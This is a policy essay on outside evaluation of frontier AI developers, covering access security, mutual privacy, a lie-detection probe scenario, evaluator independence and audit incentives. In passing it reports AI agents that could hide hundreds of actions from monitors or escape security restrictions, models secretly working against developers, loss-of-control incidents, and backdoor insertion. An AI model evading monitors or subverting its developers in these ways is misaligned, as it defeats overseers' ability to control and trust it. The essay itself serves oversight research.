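Theft of the weights would be the worst loss, and Hurel and colleagues rate the risk as high when evaluators can read a model's internals. The nearest real case is LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is good evidence that sharing a model with outsiders can leak it. But Meta had handed over the model itself without restricting access to it, so the case is much weaker evidence about evaluators who study a model that stays on the company's servers.

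Those evaluators might still be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research on recovering a model's internal parameters from its activations and gradients. Suppose one step of a model multiplies a list of 10,000 numbers by a table of weights. Someone who recorded the numbers going in and coming out for 10,000 sufficiently different tokens could, in principle, work out the whole table by solving simultaneous equations. A complete record of a model's activations therefore needs nearly as much protection as its weights. Activations from a single layer are much less revealing, because they don't include both the input and output of each step.

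Someone with only black-box access can copy a model by collecting a very large number of its answers and training another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Hurel and colleagues rate this risk as medium. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models, but the alleged abuse was of the ordinary interface, not of an evaluator's privileged access.

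A released model that handles a million requests a day answers 30,000 of them in about 43 minutes, so an evaluator who runs 30,000 tests on it adds almost nothing to the risk of distillation. Evaluation adds more risk if the model is unreleased or if the evaluator can read raw chain of thought that customers can't see.

Training methods are valuable to rivals and can leak through training data, source code, internal documents and conversations with staff. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that acquired a year's worth of improvements could cut its computing needs by almost two-thirds.

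Output probabilities can also reveal a little about a model's design. A model might calculate scores for 100,000 possible tokens from an internal list of only 10,000 numbers. Whatever the prompts, those scores can vary in only 10,000 independent ways, so someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of the list. That length is a trade secret, but it reveals far less than a copy of the model would.

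Companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take such information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The worry is reasonable because the same few organisations evaluate several competitors. METR saw raw chains of thought from four competitors in early 2026, and tried not to invite comparisons between them in its report.

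In the best-known theft case in the RUSI study, US prosecutors charged an insider, a former Google employee, with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres. Neither Hurel and colleagues nor Charnock and colleagues describe an evaluator passing one developer's methods to another. But deep access is new and this kind of leak would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

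Sensitive data is at risk when evaluators read training data, logs of real use or internal test results. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for both training data and test results. Usage logs may contain medical or financial details that users shared, and a transcript of a biology test may describe specific pathogens or a method that bypasses the model's safeguards.

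Outside partners can expose a company's data. In 2025, attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to take large volumes of data from the supplier's customers. In another case, a contractor for Anthropic left a folder of guidance for its fine-tuning work open online, although nobody found evidence of misuse. A safety evaluator with careless security could cause the same kind of loss, though neither of these partners was an evaluator.

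### What the safeguards cost an evaluator

Hurel et al. and Charnock et al. recommend many of the same protections, most of which other industries already use. Each protection also limits the evaluator in some way.

| Safeguard | How it works | What the evaluator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The company screens the evaluators and checks their organisation's security | Time before work starts; sometimes the best person for the job |
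| On-site rooms | Evaluators work on the premises with company devices and an escort | Their own tools; help from colleagues elsewhere; private conversations |
| Company-run interface | Evaluators send commands to the model and get results, but never hold the weights | Any test the interface doesn't support |
| Logging | The system records who opened or ran what, and when | The secrecy of their tests |
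| Staged access | Accounts cover only the agreed task and expire automatically | Time spent on new requests; chance discoveries |
| Exit limits | The company controls which files leave | The ability to recheck evidence later |

OpenAI has tried several of these. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal code and documentation. CNA reports that both had escorts and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) instead worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, through an OpenAI interface that provided raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model. This suits an evaluator with an existing set of tests, but someone investigating how the company trained the model would need more than an interface to the finished model.

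The assessments OpenAI announced in November show how security rules can limit an evaluator's freedom. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can use code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team.

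Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

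Restricting evaluators' conversations reduces the number of secrets they hear, but it also lets the company influence which problems they hear about. Confidentiality agreements already forbid evaluators to pass the secrets on. A rule that kept them away from discussions of unreleased products would protect secrets while interfering much less with the evaluation.

The safeguards also take up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to renegotiate every protection. A company could reduce the exposure further by relying on its own auditors, but *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* notes that this raises more doubts about independence.

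### Hiding the tests as well as the model

Evaluators also have secrets, mainly their test questions, which a company could deliberately or accidentally use to train its next model. Bucknall and colleagues call the conflict between protecting the company's secrets and protecting the evaluators' secrets a mutual privacy problem.

Let P_D be the information the developer wants to keep private and R_E the information the evaluator requires from the developer. Let P_E and R_D be the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists if both pairs overlap:

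P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

The evaluator may need activations that the developer wants to hide. The developer may also need to confirm that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed tests, even though the evaluator wants to hide those tests.

Most of the usual safeguards protect only the developer, but evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. When they send questions through a company's interface, the company can read them. Some developers offer not to store queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

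Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software recognised official test conditions and changed how the car's emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect the test, because it usually knows when an evaluation is happening and controls the system throughout.

Letting the company see the tests may make them more effective. After METR's predecessor, ARC, evaluated one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get many of the same benefits from more access and information, though they might waste time rediscovering things the company already knows. The evaluator could also run the secret tests first, then show the company some of the methods before a second round.

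Technical remedies might eventually protect both sides, but they are at an early stage:

- A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could prove that a particular model produced a score without revealing the weights. In the auditing research that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed, however, the company could still see the whole test. They knew of no work that could prove a company wasn't recording an evaluator's queries.
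- A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that processes data without letting the machine's owner read it. Researchers have demonstrated one for private AI evaluation, but it could only run benchmarks, and the evaluator had to see the model's architecture.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that such tools probably needed to become more efficient for large computations before companies could use them reliably at scale. Enclaves also required everyone involved to be online at the same time.

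A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the tests, check that each side was following the rules, and give each side only the information it needed. This would require no new technology. The obstacles are finding someone both sides trust and persuading the company to give up some control.

### Reading activations without holding the weights

An outside evaluator who wants to know whether a model's activations reveal when it is lying never needs to hold a copy of the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each, that file would take up two terabytes.

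Before the visit, the company and the evaluator agree on the claim to test, the model version and a single layer to read. Reading one layer gave most of the benefit in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiments. The company screens the evaluator's staff but can reject someone only for a stated security reason. It also gives the evaluator a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that would change if anyone altered the weights.

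The evaluator brings 3,000 test conversations to the company's premises on an encrypted drive and works on company computers with no internet connection. The company's interface runs each conversation through the model and saves one layer's activations in a workspace on the same servers, but has no command for copying the weights. If each conversation is 1,000 tokens long and the layer produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, the workspace will hold 60 gigabytes of activations. The evaluator uses 2,000 conversations to train a classifier that separates lies from honest answers, and tests it on the other 1,000.

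The company's log shows who ran each command, when, and how much data it produced, but not the text of the tests. A neutral custodian keeps a sealed copy of the text and opens it only if the company has grounds to suspect misuse.

The evaluator wants to take out a table of results, which is only a few kilobytes. If the rules allow ten megabytes out per visit, taking out the model's weights would require 200,000 visits. But a size limit wouldn't stop the evaluator from taking the classifier, which is only about 20 kilobytes, and a rival could work out the width of the layer from its length. A security officer therefore has two days to check the files against an agreed list. The evaluator leaves with the table but not the classifier, the evaluator's accounts expire, and the company wipes the workspace.

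Because the company owns the machines, it could still secretly copy the tests while they run, so the evaluator should write new ones for the next visit. The interface could also be running a different model from the one the company fingerprinted. Repeating some of the conversations on the public product might reveal a crude substitution, but probably not a subtle one.

Much of this is already close to what developers do. METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI under similar physical restrictions, and the interpretability company Goodfire has agreed to place researchers there to analyse the internals of models during training, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Independent auditors would also need a way to hide their tests from the company.

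### Which objections remain

Evaluators can study a model's internals without receiving the weights file, so the risk of theft is almost entirely a reason to avoid careless access. Fine-tuning needs more care. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, since someone could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. But if the evaluator changes only a separate copy on the company's servers, and the company deletes that copy afterwards, the changes never reach customers.

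The risk that someone will copy a model through distillation is a weak objection to evaluating a released model. For an unreleased one, the company can watch for the systematic questioning that copying requires and limit the number of queries, as long as the limit still allows enough tests.

The risk of leaking training methods is an objection to access itself, because no exit check can erase what evaluators remember, and a confidentiality agreement can only deter them from repeating it. Companies already accept this risk with their own employees, who can leave for a rival. Companies can reduce the risk by showing training secrets to few outsiders, and only when checking a claim requires it. They can also make evaluators wait before joining a competitor, though this would make it harder for evaluation organisations to recruit. The objection doesn't justify refusing evaluators a helpful-only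 model or more time to test it, since neither reveals much about how the company trains its models.

Privacy is also a valid objection when outsiders read users' conversations. Developers can reduce the exposure by removing names and by letting evaluators search the logs on site and open only the relevant passages, but a few more people will still see some private material. Dangerous test material is easier to manage because biosecurity evaluators already handle it in their own tests.

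Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement for evaluations could seriously weaken model security. This might happen if the law entitled evaluators to copies of the weights. A right to run tests on the weights without receiving copies would avoid most of that danger.

The law would also have to address developers' use of security as an excuse to withhold information. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though Infobae reports that it agreed not to do so merely because the information was unfavourable. Apollo may not be able to tell whether OpenAI kept to that agreement without seeing what it withheld. The independent mediators that Brundage and colleagues propose could ask the company what harm it fears from disclosure and whether it can offer a safer way to answer the evaluator's question.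 A company that wouldn't hand over its training data, for example, could let the evaluator search the data on its premises.

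## Can evaluators be independent and numerous enough?

An evaluator with excellent access can still fail the public if it depends on the company it examines or has too few people to do the work thoroughly. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside their offices. The negotiations that followed showed how much independence two leading developers would accept when no law required it.

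### The September promises

Amodei's September proposal would give evaluators the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. On 12 September, Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Neither promise included a description of the evaluators' daily work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a research paper released on 21 September, suggested starting with three subjects: how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend. The paper called for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways for evaluators to escalate concerns.

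Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced the choice, it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report. Accenture can supply more staff than a small nonprofit, but its joint business group with Anthropic would probably disqualify it under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. In October, Anthropic also admitted six METR employees and gave them roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

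### Who edits the report

The companies' private position appeared to differ from their public one. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. They also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

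Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. But with new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

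Anthropic's distinction between new and trusted firms is understandable, because a new firm may not know which details are sensitive. But it gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators who have the least reputation to protect them if they disagree with it. A new firm that hopes to become a trusted one has a reason to make its first report easy to approve.

OpenAI's earlier practice was often stricter than its October description. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its own model documents "where possible and relevant", which left the company to judge relevance. In June 2026, its communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

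The pilot that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI that summer shows how this control can limit what readers learn. Their two researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. They also found a possible way for its coding agents to escape security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

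OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this. The pilot served OpenAI well by revealing serious weaknesses, but it was much less useful as a public audit because outsiders couldn't judge how serious the remaining problems were.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees that autumn. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the company's ostensible reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

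The former employees say they worry that OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why there were any negotiations when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Korbak calls that promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back quietly.

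These accounts don't directly contradict each other, since the three could have broken a confidentiality rule and also be right about the evaluation programme. But as Mowshowitz points out, the dismissals could make other employees cautious whatever the reason for them. An engineer unsure which conversations with evaluators are allowed may avoid them all. A company that wanted frank conversations could publish exactly what staff may tell evaluators and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

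### The November agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro notes that California's attorney general sued the company around the same time, alleging some 80 loss-of-control incidents.

Each organisation got a different task. Apollo is investigating whether models secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models' internals during training.

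| Evaluator | Access | Duration | Choice of staff | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, rewards and monitoring records, all for agreed claims | Four months | OpenAI picks the employees Apollo can speak to; Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports, including an account of their limits |
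| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Short pilot | Unclear | OpenAI removes confidential information | Findings after redaction |
| Transluce | A handful of models, raw reasoning text, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | OpenAI approves Transluce's team | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, on released models only |
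| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Short pilot | Unclear | OpenAI removes confidential information | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms for METR and Goodfire are the least clear. Mother Jones points out that METR's "agreed access" is undefined, and finds Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks and OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo has to find the gap in the logs before it can report it. But Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

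Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the evaluator's right to describe the restrictions it worked under an essential part of the agreement. This right is a real improvement on the summer pilot. Readers may not learn what evidence was missing, but they can at least avoid mistaking the gap for a clean result.

Transluce has similar protection. It will report which access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. The restriction on internal-only models is more serious. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the team will examine at least one such model but can't publish any results about it. If that model deceived its testers and every released model behaved well, the public report could include only the good behavior.

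The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce must first raise any dispute over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to the company's executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can also contact the committee directly. Access to the committee is useful if its members are willing to act, but they would be the only people outside management who could compare the full report with the public one.

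### How far the agreements match the pledge

Unlike the assessors, OpenAI employees can presumably talk to colleagues without consulting an approved list, and can read at least some of the company's Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

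Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators after this first phase. It has agreed with Transluce that a second assessment should follow in early 2027, with access to more models and information about how test results affect release decisions.

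The assessments also cover less than the pledge suggested. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task is less extensive than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An auditor with employee-level access could be expected to check this first, and it is also the check most needed under a disclosure law.

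The agreements only partly meet GovAI's recommendations. They cover alignment and some monitoring, but they provide for pilots of weeks or months instead of continuous work and don't clearly cover the permissions of internal agents. They still allow much deeper outside testing than most developers do. The fair criticism is that OpenAI described them inaccurately in September.

### Apollo's complaint in December

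The disagreement over scope became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the entire assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

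Both descriptions may be accurate, since the largest training run is still one part of one model's training. It may be a good place to study whether training rewarded subversion. But another of the four claims Apollo agreed to assess concerns whether any model has attempted subversion during internal use, and Apollo can't determine that without records of how employees and other software used several models after they were trained.

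Neither OpenAI nor Apollo Research has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Apollo has reached a firm limit or is still negotiating. Researchers at Nightingale expect Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. But publicity is one of the few ways an evaluator can apply pressure under a voluntary agreement. If Apollo had waited until its final report to complain, much of the four months would have passed with the narrower access.

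### Who pays, who chooses and who can leave

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace. METR also took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation. Working unpaid is better than charging a fee that depends on the client's goodwill, but an unpaid evaluator still has something to lose, such as the resources OpenAI provides to Transluce.

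A simple calculation shows the temptation. Suppose a harsh report would cost an evaluator an amount L in future work. If the evaluator softens the report, there is a chance q that somebody finds out, which would cost it an amount P in penalties and reputation. Looking only at its own interests, the evaluator gains by softening the report whenever

L > q × P

If L is $1 million, P is $4 million and q is 5%, honesty costs $1 million and softening costs $200,000 on average. Honesty would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery were above 25%.

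Most evaluators care about more than money. For a nonprofit, L consists mainly of future access, which can matter a great deal to an organisation that exists to study unreleased models. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected some of their editing. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

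OpenAI chose all four organisations, and it approves the individual members of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but OpenAI could also use a vague security objection to exclude someone known for asking awkward questions. That would be harder if it had to give a written reason that an outside body could review.

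When pilots are short, a company can drop an evaluator it dislikes by not arranging another pilot. Transluce's first assessment began in early December and lasts six weeks, so it should end around mid-January. OpenAI and Transluce haven't settled the details of their second assessment, and may be negotiating them while Transluce writes its first report. A multi-year agreement that neither side could end early without giving a public reason would remove much of the pressure on an evaluator to please the company.

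Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal may show that Goodfire values its independence, but the company still shouldn't count as one of OpenAI's independent auditors. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults. That work may make models safer, but it is more like a specialist contractor's than an auditor's.

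### Shared funders and former colleagues

An evaluator may have no contract with a developer but still depend on people who own part of the company. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, AI companies, and charities linked to effective altruism. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that fund evaluators, while staff move among the companies, charities, and evaluators.

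One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed an AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded a forecasting institute that also received money from effective altruists. Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if investors in oil companies had funded the groups that inspected those companies.

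He borrows his test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". By this standard, an evaluator should disclose its funders and its staff's past employers even if nobody has altered a report.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charities, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their views. He answers that the problem is structural, not a matter of individual intentions. Defenders have a stronger reply, which is that what people learn inside AI companies is hard to learn anywhere else. Someone who has run a large training project knows where its records are and which explanations sound wrong, so excluding every former employee would make audits less competent, even though it would make them more independent.

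The evidence for influence is also indirect. Bak-Coleman maps relationships but doesn't compare evaluators' findings with their funding. He says the list of connections isn't exhaustive and that he used AI extensively to help build the visualisation. Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI during its own assessment, and before starting work, Transluce announced that its access fell short of the pledge. Organisations that cared only about pleasing OpenAI would probably have stayed quiet.

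Officials in the Trump administration distrusted evaluators with ties to effective altruism for nearly the opposite reason. They expected these evaluators to be too hostile to AI development. Shared funding could have either effect, and it could also influence which questions evaluators ask. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly built assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. For example, a funder concerned mainly with catastrophes may pay for many studies of deception and none of discriminatory medical advice.

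A second opinion is also worth less when the evaluators have similar backgrounds. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a problem. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. If they share a blind spot because they use the same methods, the chance could be as high as 30%. Three embedded organisations may therefore provide much less than three times the scrutiny of one.

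### Too few people

Independence is easier to achieve when there are many evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six reports on model evaluations from April 2025 to September 2026, five of them with a developer's cooperation. That is about one every three months from one of the best-known organisations in the field. However, METR also carried out two wider risk assessments in 2026 and reviewed risk assessments by developers.

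A broad mandate might need 96 full-time evaluators if eight developers each had continuous assessments of GovAI's three subjects and each subject needed four people. Apollo has assigned six people to OpenAI, and METR has six at Anthropic. If each evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and support, the whole system would cost $48 million a year.

METR has reportedly secured $71 million in funding commitments, a large sum for a nonprofit and enough to pay for those 96 people for about 18 months. But it is small compared with the resources of the companies METR examines. OpenAI's search of its own logs for past incidents, at more than $500,000 a day, would use up $71 million in less than five months.

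More funding can't immediately increase the number of experienced evaluators, and the protections companies want would make evaluators scarcer. If people embedded at one developer couldn't work at another, an organisation that had planned to move six specialists between two companies would need twelve. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods, which could make recruitment harder.

Evaluators will probably have to use AI agents to read records, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but agents don't yet replace experienced staff. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of those investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

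Large consultancies could supply more people, and a legal requirement would give them a reason to hire. But consultancies often want to sell other services to the same companies, as Anthropic's relationship with Accenture illustrates. A law that required many auditors quickly could therefore bring in the least independent ones first.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested whether different rules would produce more honest reports.

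They worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants, and randomly chose 233 for the new rules. The rest kept the old system, so differences between the groups should mainly reflect the rules. For the chosen plants, the researchers made four changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent technical staff to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
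- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the researchers' own measurements showed that about 59% did. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

Pollution at these plants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, a modest change relative to how widely plants differ. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This shows that more honest reports can change what companies do as well as what regulators know.

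Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is strong evidence that the old reports were wrong mainly because of the auditors' incentives.

Evaluators chosen by AI developers face a similar incentive, and the trial is a good reason to take it seriously. But auditors in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions with a standard instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit, and no such instrument exists for deception in an AI model. Even if better incentives stop evaluators from hiding problems, they can still miss problems they don't know how to find.

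The trial also tested several changes together, so legislators can't learn from it exactly how much each one contributed. Random assignment is easier with hundreds of factories than with a few developers and perhaps a dozen qualified evaluators. And unlike the embedded evaluators at OpenAI, the trial's auditors reported to a regulator with power over the factories.

### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

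New York City required audits without first building much of a system to support them. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool.

The central calculation is an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

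In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. An employer is covered only if its software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer largely decides that for itself. If its website has no audit, outsiders can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

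In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

New York's experience is a warning about audit mandates that let companies decide whether they are covered and rely on weak enforcement. It offers little evidence about whether AI evaluators would be honest or competent, because most of the employers in the study had published no audit to judge. Frontier developers are also far fewer and better known than New York employers, so a regulator should find it easier to notice a missing report. The law's focus on a narrow calculation may be the more relevant danger, since an AI audit that produced one required number could satisfy everybody while leaving out the behaviour that mattered.

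### Changing the incentives

Pooled funding would stop an evaluator from losing a fee because one company disliked its report. Legislators could fund the pool through a levy on developers. Dividing the illustrative $48 million a year equally among eight developers would cost each $6 million, which is 1.2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.03% for one earning $20 billion. A levy based on revenue would be fairer. Whoever controlled the pool could still favour friendly evaluators, so the pool would need rules for awarding money and governors from outside the industry.

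Assigning auditors to companies would address the rest of the problem. It reduces L in the calculation above, because a company that can't choose its auditor can't reward a lenient report with more work. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both leave the choice to the company, though the Act would limit the company to licensed verifiers. A regulator could instead propose two or three suitable teams and let the company reject one only for a stated conflict of interest or security reason.

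Random assignment wouldn't work everywhere yet. If only four organisations can assess a model for deception, and two have ties to the company, a random draw does little to ensure independence. An assigned team might also lack the working knowledge that a long relationship provides. Fixed terms of perhaps three years, with a protected right to finish the work, would give the team time to learn without making it permanently dependent on one client.

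Accreditation could increase the number of credible evaluators by giving new ones a way to prove themselves. California's draft registration law and the FRONTIER Act's licences are possible models. A recognised licence could replace the trial period in which Anthropic approves a new firm's reports. However, a few established organisations would control the field if the entry requirements were too strict, and companies could hire the weakest licensed auditor if the requirements were too loose. Separate licences for biology, cybersecurity and alignment would let small specialist groups take part.

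Repeat checks raise q, the chance that somebody discovers a softened report. Suppose an audit contains 50 findings and another team checks 10 of them at random. If the auditor has softened five findings, the second team has about a 69% chance of checking at least one of them. If the auditor has softened only one, the chance is 20%. Random checks are therefore much better at catching an auditor who softens findings habitually than one who lies once about a decisive finding, so the second team should always check any finding on which a release depends.

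Such checks work only if the company preserves the exact model, test settings and records that the first team used. OpenAI's decision to deactivate and encrypt the main model in the Hugging Face attack shows how preservation could conflict with containment. A company could keep an encrypted copy for a second team to run under strict controls, without returning the model to ordinary use.

A government could begin with pooled funding and repeat checks at the largest developers, where a few dozen people could do useful work, then assign evaluators more widely as more of them qualify. It couldn't responsibly require continuous, deep assessment at every developer next year, because too few independent people know how to do it.

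## Must every frontier developer be covered?

Even if inspection works well at one developer, that doesn't show every developer should have to accept it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, according to AP. The argument for covering all of them is that volunteering puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, and that a company that doesn't volunteer may pose the greatest danger.

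### The cost of going first

Brundage and colleagues argue that a market without credible audits favours careless developers. Customers can't tell a careful company from a careless one that spends less on safety but makes similar claims. If only the careful company accepts inspection, it also faces delay, expense and some exposure of its secrets, all of which its rival avoids.

Suppose, for illustration, that two developers would each earn 10 units of profit and that inspection costs a developer 2. If only one accepts inspection, the other releases its model sooner and takes 3 from the one that accepted. Each uninspected developer also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, which costs each developer 3 on average.

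| | B accepts inspection | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts inspection** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
| **A refuses** | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

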